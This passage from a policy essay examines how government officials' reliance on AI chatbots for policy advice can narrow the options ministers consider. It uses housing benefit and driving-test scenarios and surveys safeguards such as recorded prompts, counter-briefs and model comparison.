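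In *Strengthening partnerships between substance use researchers and policy makers*, 11 of 18 American interviewees mentioned without prompting that they turned to personal contacts to find research, and some trusted only researchers they already knew. The Institute for Government notes that officials who have to make policy quickly may rely on expert networks or standing advisory groups. *Evaluating and Using Observational Evidence* found that health policymakers made little direct use of scientific evidence, and if officials barely use it, a poor summary of it can't do much harm.

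JRF's other essay on AI, *Definitions, digital and distance*, gives a further reason to expect little change. When British public services first went online, they mostly moved existing forms and processes to websites rather than rethinking each service from end to end, as "digital transformation" required. AI may likewise help departments write the same briefs faster for the same readers.

This forecast is probably better than the argument with numbered premises for the decisions ministers care about most, such as income tax or a manifesto promise. But governments also settle thousands of exemptions, thresholds and definitions that no minister has promised anything about and few people lobby over. Officials often decide these from documents, so what a model leaves out has more effect. Even when ministers consult trusted contacts, a chatbot may now suggest the questions they ask.

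Researchers could test whether AI advisers affect whose advice governments hear by comparing the sources officials rely on for obscure regulations with those they rely on for prominent ones. If AI advisers have an effect, the sources for obscure regulations should shift towards the kinds chatbots favour before the sources for prominent ones do.

### Housing benefit on two courses

The same tools could lead to different results. Suppose, for example, that a government pays part of poor tenants' rent, up to a cap, and the cost is rising. A tenant whose rent is £800 a month and whose cap is £700 has to pay the other £100. If rents rise by 4% a year and the cap stays the same, that share reaches £273 a month after five years.

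In 2027 the housing minister asks a chatbot how to contain the cost of housing benefit. It suggests freezing the cap, tightening eligibility, helping claimants find work and building more homes. It does not mention paying landlords directly in return for lower rents, which a few councils have tried but published little about.

On the drifting course, nobody makes a decision about AI. An official uses the same chatbot to draft the submission, so the four options remain. Housing officers warn in the consultation that landlords are already turning claimants away, but the AI summary puts their responses under "concerns about affordability". The minister freezes the cap. In 2029 the last two analysts who understand the department's model of rents leave, and the department sets its budget on the assumption that AI will cover their work. A consultancy takes over the forecasts and runs them with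 a commercial language model. By 2031 evictions are rising. A parliamentary committee asks why the government never considered direct payments, but nobody can explain because nobody kept the prompts or drafts.

In Marciano and Craft's terms, this government was laissez-faire in 2027 and dependent by 2031. The consultancy and the model provider have gained influence even though no one at either company has a view on housing benefit.

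On the managed course, the minister asks the same question and gets the same list. An analyst who once spent a month in a council housing office notices that it leaves out direct payments, and she calls three councils. She reads the housing officers' responses herself and puts their warning on the first page of the submission. The minister still freezes the cap because the finance ministry insists, but she agrees to a review in 2029 and lets four councils try direct payments. By then, the analyst's junior colleagues have learned to run the rent model, so the department can do the review itself. The review finds that the gap is widening, and the trials give the minister some evidence for an alternative.

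Owning a model would not determine which course a government takes. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) describes ways for governments to build capacity gradually without relying wholly on vendors or developing everything themselves. A department could spend heavily on training its own model and still have no staff who notice when the model's advice leaves out an option.

For the first two years, the drifting government would look better because it would have frozen the cap sooner, with fewer staff and a shorter submission. The managing department would have to justify its analysts' salaries to the finance ministry every year, but the benefit would appear only in 2029, quite possibly under a different minister. Drift is therefore more likely unless someone with authority decides against it early.

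## How advice can be kept open to challenge

To avoid drifting, a government has to keep its advice contestable, meaning that other people can in practice see, question and replace it before the government makes a decision based on it. In the drifting scenario, a parliamentary committee asked about direct payments only once evictions were rising.

### What contestability requires

Suppose a brief about school buses reaches a minister's office at 8 p.m. for a decision at 9 the next morning. A footer discloses that officials drafted it with AI, a senior official has approved it, and it gives reasons for its recommendation. Three other ministries received copies at the same time. Despite these safeguards, nobody has time to challenge the advice.

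Each of these features helps somewhat. The footer warns readers, though AlgorithmWatch objects that a label is no safeguard if all readers can do is "be aware". The senior official may have caught a mistake, but she could also have skimmed the brief and signed it. The reasons help readers judge the recommended option, but not the options that the brief leaves out. The other ministries might have objected if they had received the brief a week earlier.

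To open the brief to challenge, the department would have had to send it, while it could still be changed, to someone who knew about school buses and had a reason to object. That person would also have needed some standing, such as the right to attach a dissenting note. Labelling the brief as AI-written matters less, because a council transport officer who knows the routes can find a mistake in it whether or not she knows that a chatbot wrote it.

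Keeping advice open to challenge doesn't oblige a minister to listen. Prasser (2006), in *Providing Advice to Government*, observes that after a scandal governments often ask why nobody told them, when in many cases somebody had.

### Third opinions and organised disagreement

Craft and Howlett quote Halligan's 1995 account, in which a good advice system was supposed to have at least three elements, all inside government: a reliable service of professional officials, political advice (usually from the minister's office), and a "third-opinion option" from a specialised or central policy unit. A minister whose officials and aides disagree can then consult that unit.

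In *Why ministers need alternative sources of advice to the civil service* (2022), the economist George Yarrow describes a 1980s committee under Alan Peacock that examined how to finance the BBC. Two outside teams estimated the likely effects and were told not to talk to each other or to the Home Office's own team. They approached the problem differently and reached very similar figures, which was good evidence because neither could have copied the other. Keeping them apart would have achieved much less if both had started by asking the same chatbot.

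Yarrow says such exercises have been rare and have depended on the right people happening to come together. He wants a permanent service that any minister can use. Permanent bodies can also come under pressure. Strategic Analysis Australia's *The Varghese review* attacks an Australian review of public funding for outside security research. The head of the prime minister's department commissioned the review, and a former head of the foreign ministry wrote it. The review's stated purpose is to ensure contestability, but the critics believe it will make outside researchers more compliant. The critics have a stake in the matter, since former staff of one of the affected institutes founded their organisation, but funders do have some power over the outside advice they pay for.

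Governments can also buy a third opinion when they need one. In 1994 the New Zealand political scientist Jonathan Boston examined the limits of contracting out policy advice. Besides paying the fee, the department has to write the specification, share confidential information and judge the result. A chatbot removes most of the fee and most of the work of writing a specification, but someone still has to judge the result.

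Adding advisers doesn't ensure that they engage with each other's arguments. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the American political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that a president's staff organise disagreement among advisers. The staff would make sure that every interesting option had an advocate, and would give extra help to advocates who had fewer resources. They would also look for faults in the process and correct them before they affected the choice. George identified nine types of fault by studying American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation. He distinguished multiple advocacy from ordinary bureaucratic competition, where nobody ensures that the debate is balanced.

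George wanted the president's special assistant for national security to act as custodian of the process. He thought the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policies in public or carry out decisions, because these jobs would conflict with running a fair debate. A ministry that asks one model to summarise every side's case and then recommend an option combines two of the jobs he wanted to separate. But AI could help with his other requirement by giving a poorly staffed advocate some of the analysis that a finance ministry already has.

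George and Eric Stern later reviewed three decades of research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They found that devil's advocates, people whom a leader asks to argue against the favoured option, helped somewhat but were hard to use well. Practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped to uncover avoidable errors. But governments had applied these practices unevenly, which made them hard to evaluate, and George was assessing his own idea.

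### Britain's contestable policy-making

In its 2012 civil service reform plan, the British government said that Whitehall had a near-monopoly on policy development and that policies faced too little outside challenge before they were announced. To open up policy advice, it created the Contestable Policy Fund, which paid outsiders to develop policy on ministers' priorities. The fund was "contestable" in the sense that suppliers could compete for the work, which is narrower than being able to challenge the advice.

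In *Externalisation and politicisation in policy advisory systems*, Diamond studied the fund using documents and 17 interviews. The fund paid for 18 projects in ten departments over three years, with nine in the first, seven in the second and only two in the third. The think tank Demos worked on housing for older people, Deloitte reviewed youth offending teams, and a charity worked on children's mental health.

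The most controversial project was about the civil service. Francis Maude, the minister responsible for civil service reform, commissioned the think tank IPPR to examine how other countries organised theirs. The work cost £50,000, half from the fund and half from the Cabinet Office. IPPR proposed that the prime minister should have a say in choosing top officials, and that ministers should have larger personal offices combining officials, experts and political aides. The prime minister got a choice, but only from a list that the Civil Service Commission had approved. Five departments adopted the larger offices, but the government had abandoned the idea by 2015.

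Several things limited the fund's effect. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government found its projects hard to distinguish from research that departments already commissioned. Outsiders also lacked inside knowledge, and a former Treasury official told Diamond that IPPR's team had been left "very exposed" because it couldn't handle interested parties, brief the minister or steer its proposals through Whitehall. Diamond also argues that ministers wanted more control over policy rather than a wider debate, while decisions remained largely secret.

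Diamond concludes that such reforms made policy-making more fragmented by separating the people who proposed policies from those who had to carry them out. A small fund can hardly have caused much of this, and he also bases the wider claim on many other changes. One of his interviewees, a former head of the prime minister's strategy unit, denied that officials had ever had a monopoly on policy advice.

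Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, was happy for officials to commission and combine outside advice, but worried about outside groups advising ministers directly, because they often had an agenda. His concern also applies to chatbots, whose answers can pass on a group's case without anyone in the department assessing it.

The IPPR report was nevertheless more open to challenge than most advice to ministers. It was public, so a parliamentary committee could criticise it for picking features of other countries' systems without considering their context. A confidential submission with the same proposals might never have faced that criticism.

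### What "human oversight" asks of officials

Governments' rules on AI usually require a person to oversee it. AlgorithmWatch examined rules in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the European Union's institutions, and objected that they seldom explain what oversight involves. Britain's AI Playbook tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs", which assumes that a reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines call for traceable results and human oversight, but let authorities decide which steps can use AI. The Swiss government's AI centre goes further, requiring officials to be able to justify any decision based on generative AI, but doesn't explain how.

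An official could check every fact in a brief, satisfy most of these rules and still miss a slanted choice of options. AlgorithmWatch published its own guidelines in 2026 to fill this gap. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, by Helming and Marsh, treats a chatbot's output as a first draft containing choices the user didn't make. It requires users to show how they challenged or accepted those choices, and their organisation to discuss what it learns.

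The guidelines cover any use of a chatbot that might affect the goal, whose interests count, which options officials consider or how they justify a recommendation. Copying data from documents into a table would usually fall outside them. For the uses they cover, one named person is responsible for how the chatbot is used and another checks the work. The person responsible keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what she accepted or doubted, and which other framings of the issue she explored. If the record is missing, the checker sends the work back. Helming and Marsh treat an approver's inability to point to any alternative framing as a sign of rubber-stamping.

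*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* focuses more on institutions. Its five principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control includes choosing the model and infrastructure deliberately, because providers can change their terms without notice. Fairness means identifying whom a model has under-represented and looking for their evidence elsewhere. Officials should disclose more about their use of a model as its role moves from polishing language to contributing substance. By that standard, "drafted with AI" is not enough disclosure for the school bus brief.

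*Balancing innovation and accountability* (Bennett Institute for Public Policy, 2025) describes a guide for British officials that sets four levels of AI use, from basic tasks to critical decisions, with safeguards for each. The guide also classes uses as prohibited, restricted or controlled, mainly to protect information. An official could follow all the security rules and still give a minister a one-sided list of options.

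None of the three publications reports a trial showing that officials who follow its advice produce better briefs. Helming and Marsh illustrate their steps with invented scenes about a brief on traffic congestion, so their guidelines are reasonable but still need testing.

### Four ways to read the same documents

An experiment at Cambridge shows why officials need to record how they used a model. Leam describes how Turobov and Coyle used four methods to sort 63 United Nations documents on AI into themes. Each method involved labelling meaningful passages with "codes" and grouping the codes into themes, or doing something equivalent with software.

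| Method | Result | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The standard for depth; caught implied relationships and unstated assumptions | Everything |
| A custom version of GPT-4 with a written protocol | 713 codes, each with a quotation; 12 themes | How to build the themes and whether the output was sound |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations; 57 overlapping themes, later 9 | The instructions and the rules for merging themes |
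| A statistical model that finds words used together | 14 rough topics, without quotations | What the topics meant |

The script analysed each document separately and so produced many overlapping themes. Turobov and Coyle wrote the rules for merging them and checked the nine that remained, so the results depended on human choices even though the script had seemed to need the fewest. Anyone who wants to challenge those nine themes needs to see the rules. If a consultation summary puts taxpayers' costs and claimants' lost wages under one heading, its critics also need to see the rules for grouping them.

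A reader who doubts a code can check its quotation, but the list won't help her find passages that the model failed to code. The experts did notice what the texts left implicit, but the test couldn't show what they missed because it used their reading as the standard. The test also used GPT models from 2024, and newer models handle long documents much better.

Turobov and Coyle recommend that analysts normally use the second method in the table and develop the themes themselves. Each product should have its own written protocol, and a department's accountable officer should approve the method. Critics could then challenge the protocol, and the officer could answer them.

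### Safeguards available now

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording prompts and drafts | A slanted question; an option somebody deleted | An option that no draft contained | Some time on every paper; more guarded writing |
| Varying the question | Advice that changes to suit the user | Options the model omits under every wording | Minutes, and a temptation to pick the favourite answer |
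| Comparing models | One provider's slant; a faulty update | Errors the models share | More text to read |
| A counter-brief written by a person | Missing options and hidden assumptions | Whatever its author doesn't know either | Hours or days of an analyst's time |
| Keeping some analysis AI-free | Convergence on a model's framing; loss of skill | Mistakes people make without AI | Slower work |
| Public registers and information requests | Undisclosed tools; patterns across many decisions | Much everyday chatbot use | Staff time; usually too late for the decision |
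| Contract terms on updates and exit | Sudden changes; dependence on one provider | A slant present from the start | Higher prices or slower upgrades |
| Publicly run models | A provider's power to change, watch or withdraw the model | Slants from training | Hardware and skilled staff |

Varying the question is the easiest of these to start. Helming and Marsh recommend a "swap test", in which the user changes the stated audience or concern and checks whether the recommendation changes. A user can also remove the source's name from an argument and ask what evidence would be needed to accept the claim. But an official who tries eight wordings and reports only the answer she likes makes the advice worse. She should record all eight answers, or choose the wordings before seeing any answers.

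When several people using chatbots reach the same conclusion, Helming and Marsh advise treating their agreement as "shared influence" rather than consensus. Models from different companies may also share errors, so agreement between them calls for the same caution. Disagreement between models is more informative because it shows officials which claims to investigate.

AlgorithmWatch's own research is a small example of how to keep some analysis free of AI. Michele Loi used generative AI for research, argument and writing, while his co-author Oliver Marsh used it only at the end, to look for problems and omissions. They discussed the framing throughout, and Marsh had the final say. A ministry could organise its teams this way at little cost, provided the person working without AI had enough time and seniority to insist on a different framing.

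Records also help a department remember what it has tried. Prasser describes a science and technology unit that the Queensland government created in 1994, abolished in 1998 and set up again in 2000. Its new staff did not know what their predecessors had done. If officials kept only the final AI-assisted paper, their successors would not know which options the officials had rejected or why.

Public registers list many of the tools that governments use. AlgorithmWatch found useful information in the German, Swiss and British registers, but little about how the tools affect decisions. Information requests can reveal more, as the release of Peter Kyle's prompts showed, but the British government later rejected broader requests as "vexatious", a legal term that can cover requests that would take too much work. If officials filed each policy prompt with the submission it contributed to, the department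 would have far less material to search and sort. Some officials might then write their prompts with publication in mind, or use their own phones instead.

Information laws would still usually expose a problem only after the decision. Prasser doubts that they work well in Australia, and credits royal commissions, which can compel evidence, with revealing suppressed advice. In 2005, two such inquiries in Queensland showed that health ministers and cabinets had suppressed complaints about overseas doctors and information about public hospitals. The prospect of an inquiry can make officials more careful, but only if records are kept for longer than the 30 days that Redbox keeps them.

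Contracts could require the provider to give notice before an update, keep the old version available for comparison, disclose default instructions, and supply a usable copy of the department's records if the department leaves. These terms would make it easier for the department to notice changes and to leave, but they can't override an order from the provider's own government.

Turobov and Coyle expect governments to move from commercial models towards systems they run themselves and train further on their own documents. In their experiment, both methods that produced quotations at scale sent documents to a company, which some departments' data rules would forbid. Running their own systems would solve that problem for governments, but a model trained on a ministry's past papers may also pick up the ministry's habits, so outsiders would have more reason to ask for a way to challenge the model.

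### When scrutineers use the same tools

A government may feel safer using AI if an independent body checks the result, but that body may be using AI too. In 2025, the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee tested AI on the impact assessments that departments prepare for new regulations. Its staff found AI helpful for taking minutes, searching hundreds of past opinions and drafting routine documents.

They also wrote a master prompt that drafts the committee's opinions, but struggled to set the right level of criticism. If the prompt was too harsh, the model objected to everything, and if it was too lenient, the model missed real gaps. The right setting also varied with the quality of the assessment. So whoever adjusts the prompt affects how strict the scrutiny is, perhaps without the committee voting on the change.

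The committee's idea of offering departments AI feedback before they formally submit an assessment would also make it harder to check submissions with the same tool, because a clean result would show only that departments had already used it. Suppose a batch of draft assessments contains 100 flaws and the tool can detect 60. If departments correct those 60 before submitting, the committee will find almost nothing when it runs the tool, although 40 flaws remain.

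Departments would still have produced better assessments, and the committee's experts could spend all their time on the 40 harder flaws. But a tired reviewer might be wrongly reassured by the clean result. The committee has asked whether AI feedback would teach departments to game the system, and whether early informal comments would weaken formal scrutiny by creating expectations about the verdict.

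To reduce these risks, members could write down their main doubts before seeing the AI's draft, and have a person fully review a random sample of assessments that passed the tool's check. Using a different model would help to the extent that it makes different mistakes. But the committee uses only AI tools authorised by the trade department, which sponsors it. Although this is a sensible security rule, it lets a department whose assessments the committee reviews decide which tools the committee may use.

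### One submission from start to finish

Suppose a transport minister wants to shorten the wait for driving tests. A chatbot suggests hiring examiners, paying overtime, charging for late cancellations and stopping companies from reselling test slots. It doesn't suggest asking driving instructors to confirm that learners are ready.

That omission matters because half of the candidates fail. Examiners know that many learners book early because the wait is so long, then take the test before they are ready. If learners keep trying until they pass, a 50% pass rate means they take an average of two tests each (1 ÷ 0.5). A 60% pass rate would reduce this to 1.67, cutting demand by a sixth without any new examiners.

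The procedure below combines Helming and Marsh's steps with a counter-brief and a comparison of models. The times are rough guesses.

| Step | Time | Could it catch the missing option? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager decides that the chatbot could affect the options, and names an owner and a checker | 10 minutes | No |
| The owner lists options and affected groups from the department's files before opening the chatbot | 45 minutes | Unlikely, as she is new to the subject |
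| She asks the chatbot a neutral question, then asks again from each group's point of view | 1.5 hours | Possibly, if instructors are on her list |
| She puts the neutral question to another company's model | 20 minutes | Possibly, but it may have the same gap |
| She telephones two test centres and asks what they would change | 1 hour | Very likely |
| A colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answers writes a one-page counter-brief from original sources | 4 hours | Fairly likely, if he looks at why people retake the test |
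| The owner records where each option came from and why she rejected any | 30 minutes | Only indirectly |
| The checker reads the record and the draft | 45 minutes | Only indirectly |

The official's telephone calls are the best chance to challenge the chatbot's advice, but if she reads out its four options and asks which is best, an examiner may choose overtime and never mention unprepared learners. She should ask examiners for their own proposals before reading out the chatbot's, just as a manager in Helming and Marsh's invented scenes insists on asking experts for theirs before showing them the department's.

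The checker can't see the missing option, because no draft contains it. But if the record lists sources as well as prompts, he can see that every idea came from a chatbot or the department's own files. He can then ask why nobody has spoken to an examiner, even if he knows nothing about driving tests.

Suppose an examiner suggests the readiness check. The owner asks an instructors' association about it, and the association objects that its members would be blamed when learners failed. The submission gives the minister all five options, the source of each, and the association's objection. She may still prefer overtime, but she has the information to challenge her officials' recommendation. The other ministries that receive the submission a week before the decision have it too.

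In the last step of Helming and Marsh's procedure, the team periodically reviews a sample of its papers. If it finds that nobody called front-line staff for half of them, it can add such staff to a standing list of people to consult. The procedure can still fail, for example if someone calls two test centres whose candidates are unusually well prepared.

### The time that ministers lack

The steps for the driving test submission take nine hours, and ministers often want an answer the same day. AlgorithmWatch anticipates the objection that safeguards add friction to work that is already slow and bureaucratic, and replies that safeguards and the friction they bring are integral to democracy. This is a good reason to accept some delay, but a department would still have to find the nine hours.

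The policy unit in the earlier example has 20 analysts and 200 papers a year. At nine hours a paper, the full procedure would take 1,800 hours. If AI saves each analyst two hours a week for 45 weeks, the unit also saves 1,800 hours. It could therefore check every paper thoroughly, but none of the saved time would be left for visits or training, and the finance ministry could not cut any posts on the basis of those savings.

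The unit could save time by applying the full procedure only to decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, and to a random tenth of the rest. For other papers, the owner would write her own list first, make one or two calls and record her sources, which takes a little over two hours. The random checks would mainly reveal recurring problems. Suppose a fifth of papers lack a workable option and the full procedure finds the gap half the time. The chance that 20 checked papers expose at least one such gap is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The unit would probably learn of the problem, but most of the affected papers would already have gone to the minister.

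When a minister really does have only an hour, nobody can properly contest the advice beforehand. Officials can still list what they didn't check and attach an end date to the decision, so that keeping the policy requires a new decision, made with time for objections. This would work for emergency limits on animal movements during a disease outbreak. A minister can't easily undo the sale of a port, so her officials should insist on the full nine hours before she signs.
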